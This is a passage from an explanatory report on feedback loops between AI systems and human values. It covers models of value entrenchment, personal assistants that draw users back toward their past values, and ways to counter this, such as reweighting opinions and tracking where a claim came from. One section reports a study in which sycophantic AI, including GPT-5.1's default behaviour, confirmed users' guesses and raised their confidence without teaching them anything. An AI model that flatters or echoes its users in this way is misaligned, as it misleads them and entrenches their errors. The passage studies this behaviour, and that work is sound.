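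The measure also tracks which subjects people discuss rather than their opinions about them. A thousand people arguing on both sides of abortion would score as less diverse than a thousand people who agree about everything but discuss different topics. Even if people's values did become more alike, that would be as consistent with a pull toward the model's own leanings as with entrenchment.

### Personal assistants and changing times

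Values can become entrenched even when people don't share one AI. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a society where everyone has a separate AI assistant. Each assistant keeps and acts on a record of its user's values. The record is always somewhat out of date, and the assistant draws the user back toward the values in it.

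Call the user's values V, the assistant's record of them M, and the values that suit current social conditions E. At each step,

new M = (1 − r) × M + r × V

new V = V + a × (M − V) + w × (E − V) + influence of neighbours + a small random change

The first rule makes the record a running average of the user's past values, and *r* is how quickly it updates. In the second, *a* is how strongly the assistant influences the user, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from conditions around her. Tomašev and colleagues call *a* "alignment strength", though they admit the usage is unusual.

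If social conditions move steadily at speed *v*, the user follows them at a constant distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + a / r)

Without an assistant, the lag would be v / w. The paper sets *a* and *r* to 0.1 by default, so the assistant doubles the lag. Raising *a* to 0.5 makes it six times v / w. Influence from other people doesn't reduce the average lag if everyone faces the same conditions, because their neighbours are behind too.

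The distance between the user and the assistant's record, however, is v / r and doesn't grow with the assistant's pull. The user and the record can both fall far behind while staying close to each other. The model assumes that people keep using an assistant that matches them, so usage stays high, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

A sudden change in conditions has a similar effect. In an original calculation from these equations, with *w* at its default of 0.05, an average user without an assistant covers half the distance to the new conditions in about 14 steps. This takes about 25 steps with the default pull and about 80 with a pull of 0.5. The pull delays the user but doesn't cause permanent lock-in, because once conditions stop changing, the record catches up with the user and the difference M − V disappears, along with the pull. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system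 always returns to equilibrium after a shock.

The delay becomes more serious if social conditions partly depend on what people think. Suppose institutions respond to people's values as quickly as people learn from institutions. Even without assistants, people's lag would then cut the pace of social change to half of what outside forces alone would produce. With the default assistants, the pace would fall to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

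Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that weaken their pull toward a user's past values when the user falls behind social change. In simulations this worked well only if the assistant also updated its record of the user's values faster. Otherwise, the user moved back toward the old values once the pull returned. In practice, nobody can directly measure which values suit the times, so an assistant would have to rely on indirect signs. It might also be a mistake to treat every social change as one people ought to follow. Tomašev and colleagues note that a pull toward past values could protect people if society was abandoning human rights. They chose their model's settings rather than estimating them from how real people respond to assistants.

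### A model that only agrees

An assistant whose record updated instantly would reflect its user's current view. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a version of this in which a user tells an AI system her view and the system produces an example that would be typical if she were right. She mistakes the example for a new observation of the world and updates her view by Bayes' rule.

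In the earlier example with two norms, a user gives norm A a probability of 70% and norm B 30%, and verdicts match norms 80% of the time. She tells the AI system these probabilities, so it shows her a verdict for A 62% of the time. A verdict for A raises her probability for A to 90%, and a verdict for B lowers it to 37%. Her average probability for A after a verdict is 0.62 × 90% + 0.38 × 37%, or 70%, the same as before.

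Individual users don't stay at 70%, though. As the exchanges continue, each one becomes nearly certain of one norm. Out of 100 such users, about 70 end up sure of A and 30 sure of B. This split matches their initial uncertainty, but each user has become more confident without learning anything. In the lock-in model, everyone hears the same AI system and converges on one view, whereas echoing each user separately preserves disagreement and makes it more entrenched.

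Batista and Griffiths tested the effect on confidence with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence. They then saw two more sequences and guessed again after each. The rule was just that all three numbers were even, but most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

| How GPT-5.1 chose the new sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
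|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1's default behavior had about the same effect as instructing it to confirm people's guesses. Five times as many people found the rule when they saw random examples instead. Those who didn't find it were also much less confident, which is appropriate since most of them were wrong. However, the difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting people's guesses was not statistically significant, so the evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about discovery.

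This was a low-stakes puzzle with a right answer, and Batista and Griffiths say the effect on political or social beliefs could be weaker or stronger. They cite research closer to values. In one study, brief conversations with agreeable AI systems made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In another, such systems made people less willing to repair personal conflicts and more convinced that they were right.

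### Giving the model values of its own

The AI systems in all these models start with no values. They aggregate, record or repeat people's beliefs. The models therefore predict entrenchment, in which past or accidental human views last longer than they should. They don't predict that people's views will move toward the AI's own bias, because it has none. Two communities that started with opposite views of promise-keeping could use the same system and stay opposed.

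Tomašev and colleagues show in an appendix how this changes when a developer also trains every assistant toward a fixed set of written values, C. The rule for updating the record gains a term, c × (C − M), where *c* is how strongly the written values draw the assistant. If conditions are stable and neighbours have no influence, people settle between E and C, and the weight of C is

a × c / (a × c + w × (r + c))

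This is the earlier alternating-chain formula with different symbols, and E replaces people's prior. In the table, E is 80% for the strict norm of promise-keeping and C is 20%, and *r* and *w* have their default values.

| Assistant's pull on people (a) | Written values' pull on the assistant (c) | Weight of written values | People settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 71% |
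| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 30% |

Without written values, even a strong pull from the assistant has no lasting effect once conditions are stable. Written values keep people away from the values that suit their conditions for as long as the developer keeps the written values fixed, and a small *c* can be enough to do this if people are easily influenced. Personal assistants also become a hub again, because they all share the same C. Suppose two groups that never meet live in conditions that suit values of +1 and −1, and the written values are at 0. If *a* and *c* are both 0.1, each group ends up halfway to 0.

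The lock-in model can also include a bias in the AI system, represented as an initial opinion with as much weight as a few measurements. An original extension of Qiu and colleagues' equations suggests that this opinion behaves like any other early evidence. Below the threshold, people's measurements gradually outweigh it, but above the threshold it circulates and grows along with users' first impressions, and part of it becomes permanent. Entrenchment can therefore preserve an AI system's bias as well as a human one, even if the developer never renews it.

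Real systems probably combine these effects, since language models have moral leanings of their own and also tend to agree with their users. Researchers could separate the two by following communities that start with different views and use the same model. If the model's values are influencing the communities, their views should converge, then shift again when the developer changes the model's written values. If the loop is only entrenching what people already thought, the communities should stay apart, and that change should make little difference.

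## What can keep a chain from settling at its learners' biases?

The proof that a chain settles at its learners' prior assumes that learners get all their information from the person before them. But people also observe the world directly, choose whom to learn from, and sometimes turn against a source. Platforms and developers can change what reaches the next learner. Researchers have tested these mechanisms with words, puzzles, coloured dots and news articles, but not with values, so extending the results to values is partly guesswork.

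### Evidence from outside the chain

The classic proof assumes that a learner's hypotheses make no difference to what she expects to see in the world. A language tells her what to call an event, for example, but not how often such events happen. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped this assumption, and they returned to the argument in a journal article, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014). If *x* is what a learner observes for herself and Q(x) is how often the world produces it, the long-run probability of a hypothesis *h* is approximately

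Σ_x p(h | x) × Q(x)

This is the average posterior that learners would reach from their own observations alone. If they observe nothing, it is the prior. The approximation requires each learner to see a fairly representative sample of the world.

Outside evidence can change where a chain settles if it reaches every learner afresh, as the prior does, whereas evidence given only to the first learner fades. Suppose a newcomer gives the strict norm of promise-keeping a prior of 20%, and thinks that people break 10% of their promises under the strict norm and 30% under the lenient one. Seeing one broken promise out of ten raises her probability for the strict norm to 44%. If every newcomer sees the same record, a chain of sampling learners settles at 44% instead of 20%, whatever verdicts they pass on. If they each see two broken promises out of twenty, it settles at 72%.

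To test the idea on people, Perfors and Navarro used 36 squares that varied in size and in shade from black to white. In one condition, the sizes fell into two groups, small and large. In another, the shades fell into two groups, dark and light. In a third, both features varied evenly. The first participant in each chain learned random words for half of the squares and then named all 36, and the next participant learned from those names.

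After 20 participants, people sorted the squares mainly by size where the sizes were grouped, and mainly by shade where the shades were grouped. Perfors and Navarro scored how closely the words matched each way of sorting, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The scores averaged about 0.70 for the expected way and below 0.1 for the other. Where both features varied evenly, neither way of sorting matched the words much better than chance. The results are consistent, but they come from only two chains in each condition, and the researchers call them somewhat preliminary.

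The squares made some distinctions more useful than others without showing participants which words were right. The closest counterpart for values may be the cases that people have to judge. If nearly all the broken promises in a community are either careless or unavoidable, its norms will probably distinguish between the two. People who mostly discuss hypothetical cases invented by a model would be getting this part of their evidence from the model, which is itself part of the chain.

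Consequences that people experience firsthand could also keep a chain from settling at its learners' biases. Someone who breaks a promise may see how much it hurts a friend, whatever a model has told her about breaking it. But this changes her view of promises only because she already cares about her friend. Seeing consequences can correct a mistaken belief about how a norm affects people more easily than it can settle how much each effect matters.

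Another source is testimony from people who don't use AI systems, or from books written before those systems existed. An original extension of the alternating-chain formula suggests how much this could help. Suppose people and models each give half the weight to what they hear, so that the models' prior has a third of the weight in people's long-run view. If people also receive outside testimony that counts for as much as the models' verdicts, the weight of the models' prior falls to a fifth. If that testimony supports people's own starting point of 80% for the strict norm, they settle at 68% instead of 60%. This works only if the models haven't influenced the witnesses, which becomes harder to ensure as more people use the same models.

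### Choosing whom to copy

Even when every learner can test their ideas, a chain can stop well short of the best answer. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) had 1,000 people design arrowheads for a virtual hunt, in 100 chains of ten. Each participant briefly saw the previous person's design, rebuilt it from memory, and tested four variations, learning how many calories each would earn. The chains were split into four groups, each with a different best combination of length and width. Designs scored higher the closer they were to the best one, so no other design outscored all the designs near it.

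Another 250 people only copied arrowheads from memory, which showed the shape people drifted toward when they had nothing to gain. Participants who could earn calories averaged 950 when the best design was closest to this shape and 856 when it was furthest away. On average, their chains covered only about a third of the distance from this shape to the best one, and scores stopped improving reliably after the third generation.

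Their model explains this as a balance between testing and imperfect memory. Suppose that in each generation, testing moves a design a fraction *a* of the way toward the best one, and imperfect memory moves it a fraction λ of the way back toward the familiar shape. The design then settles at a share a / (a + λ) of the distance from the familiar shape to the best one. If it settles a third of the way, λ is about twice *a*, which means that memory had about twice as strong an effect as testing.

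Participants in these chains had to start from whatever the previous person left them. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) let people choose whom to learn from. Their 3,450 participants, in 20 populations of 12 generations, had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and earned more for using fewer comparisons. After the first generation, each person could learn from up to three of eight people in the previous generation. In only half of the populations could they see how well those eight had done.

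Two strategies became common. One was a fixed list of 15 comparisons, which always works and is easy to explain. The other was more efficient and sometimes needed only five comparisons, but each step depended on the results of earlier ones, so it was harder to describe and learn. In the last four generations, the fixed list dominated nine of the ten populations where people couldn't see scores. The more efficient strategy came to dominate eight of the ten where they could. Each pair of populations shared a first generation, so different starting strategies can't explain this.

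Choosing teachers didn't make the harder strategy easier to learn. About 65% of people who learned from a high scorer failed to become high scorers themselves. In a chain where each person has one student, a strategy that 35% of students pick up has only about a 4% chance of surviving three steps. But if each successful user attracts three students, an average of about one will learn it, and the strategy can continue. This is the report's own calculation, and it is rough because participants could combine several teachers. It shows why a population can keep an idea that most of its members fail to learn, as also happened with the machine strategy that survived in the later network game.

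People have no scores to compare on moral questions, so they often copy those who are admired, rich or confident, though none of these traits reliably indicates good values. They might do better to copy someone whose friendships have lasted or whose community treats strangers well, but they would already need values to judge that these are the right signs.

Choosing among AI systems may also offer less variety than it seems. If several models have similar moral leanings, picking the best one can't move people far from those leanings. And if people choose the model they find most agreeable, selection could strengthen a bias. Selection, like filtering training data, can't remove an undetected leaning.

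### Correcting a skewed sample

Someone may also learn from a group whose members all lean the same way. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested a correction that changes which opinions a person sees. Participants looked at 100 blue and green dots for one second and earned money for correctly judging which colour was more common. To create a bias, the researchers also paid a bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever the participant answered, so people had a reason to hope for more of that colour.

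In the second of the three experiments, some participants judged alone. Others belonged to networks in which everyone had the same favoured colour, and saw how eight earlier members had judged the same display. In a third condition, the researchers reweighted those judgements before showing them. The weight of a judgement was the probability that the wider population would give it, divided by the probability that the person who made it would.

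For example, suppose each member of a network has a 70% chance of answering "green" about a display that splits the wider population evenly. A "green" answer gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71, and a "blue" answer gets 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67. If six of the eight members answered "green", these weights reduce the green share from 75% to about 56%. The next participant would typically see four or five "green" answers instead of six, all drawn from her own network.

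| Condition | Chose their favoured colour | Chose the correct colour |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary network | 56.7% | 63.0% |
| Network with reweighting | 54.5% | 62.1% |

Reweighting removed most of the bias that the network had added and kept nearly all the gain in accuracy. The last two accuracy figures didn't differ significantly. In a third experiment, judgements from more biased people were more likely to be passed on, as can happen on social media. This raised the share of favoured answers from 52.7% to 57.6%, and reweighting lowered it to 54.0%. But reweighting didn't remove the bias that people brought with them, and these participants still chose their favoured colour more than half the time.

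The method is attractive for values because it doesn't need a right answer. A developer could use it on the ratings that train a model, for instance by giving less weight to a view that is much more common among the model's heavy users than in the whole population. The developer would have to estimate each rater's leaning, which Hardy and colleagues did from 16 judgements per person.

The developer would also have to decide whose opinions make up the target. In the experiment, equal numbers of networks favoured blue and green, so the biases in the wider population roughly cancelled out. If a widely used model had already shifted almost everyone's views in the same direction, the target would include that shift. A target based on opinions from before the model's release would avoid this, but it would count every later change of mind as an error. Hardy and colleagues add that changing what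 people see may have less effect on complex subjects that involve their identities and experiences.

### Keeping track of where a claim came from

Reweighting corrects for who is speaking, but it doesn't show whether two speakers got their opinion from the same source. Treating such opinions as independent evidence is the double counting that drives the lock-in model. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to avoid it. A report's provenance is the record of where it came from, in particular whether it contains a new observation or repeats an old one.

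The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on invented yes-or-no questions about things like the position of a valve. Each prompt contained several reports and stated which of them repeated earlier ones. The training rewarded the models for leaving their answer unchanged after a repeat and for adjusting it by the right amount after a new observation, however many repeats had come before. For comparison, they trained other copies only to give the right probability for individual prompts.

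After eight repeats that added no evidence, the comparison models' answers had moved by averages of 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into about 73% or 75%. The new training reduced this drift by 91% in Qwen and 89% in Phi.

A model could achieve this by ignoring everything it reads, so the researchers also compared prompts in which the same person reported the same result, either as a repeat or as a new measurement. The comparison models barely distinguished between the two. After the new training, models distinguished between them a little over three quarters as much as Bayes' rule requires.

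Huang and colleagues then simulated a loop between a model and people. In each of three rounds, the model saw its own answer again, along with one to three repeats of it from simulated people, with more repeats when the model was confident. After the last round, the model received one new observation. The new training reduced the drift during the loop, the error in how the model responded to the new observation, and the error in its final answer. The reductions were 65% to 77% in Qwen and 79% to 91% in Phi. No real people took part, and the simulated people followed a fixed rule.

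The task was also easier for the models than it would be in real conversations, because the prompts always told them correctly which reports were repeats. People often forget where they picked up an opinion. With values, it can also be unclear what counts as a repeat. If a model gives someone an argument for leniency about promises, and she thinks it over and agrees, her agreement partly echoes the model and partly reflects her own judgement. A developer who counted it in full would be treating some of the model's view as hers, but would lose some evidence about her values by discarding it.

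Better tracking would mainly help against entrenchment, since it does nothing to change the moral leaning that a model brings to every conversation.

### Turning away from what sounds like AI

People can also resist a model's influence by deliberately moving away from its output. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, studied this with writing style. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 news articles of about 200 words, and each started a chain of five people. Each participant edited the text to make it more convincing as human writing, explained every change, and said whether the new version was an improvement.

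Participants also saw two examples of the AI system's supposed current style. After the first generation, GPT-5.2 wrote these examples by imitating the previous participant's edits. This setup simulated a model that learns from people's attempts to sound different from it, so that any change that works soon stops being distinctive.

A chain would have stopped early if two participants in a row thought they had failed to improve the text, but no chain did. Only five of the 105 participants reported failure, although three of them were in the last generation. Mezeklieva therefore concludes that people could keep finding ways to set the text apart, at least for five generations. The evidence for this is weak because it depends entirely on participants' judgments of their own work. The thesis doesn't report whether other readers found the later versions more human.

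Surprisingly, the vocabulary became steadily less varied, both within individual texts and across all the texts of a generation. Sentence structure stayed about equally complex. Errors became slightly more common in the early generations, but this trend wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. People who were trying to stand apart from a machine thus ended up with plainer, more uniform writing. But every chain had the same instructions, so the vocabulary might have narrowed in much the same way if five people had edited the articles for any other reason.

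People who react against a model are still influenced by it, but in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example of negative responsiveness. If people wanted above all to differ from the models, and the models kept learning from them, both could keep changing without ever settling. This might do little harm if only writing styles were changing. But a model's support for a norm is a poor reason to abandon it, and people who did so could give up views that were right.

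People also have to recognise a model's influence before they can react against it. Mezeklieva cites research on the word "delve", which became less common in scientific abstracts after academics identified it as a sign of ChatGPT. ChatGPT also favours "significant", but that word had attracted less attention and kept spreading. A moral leaning may spread in the same way. Few users would notice that a model mentions autonomy four times as often as people do, since each mention could seem reasonable.
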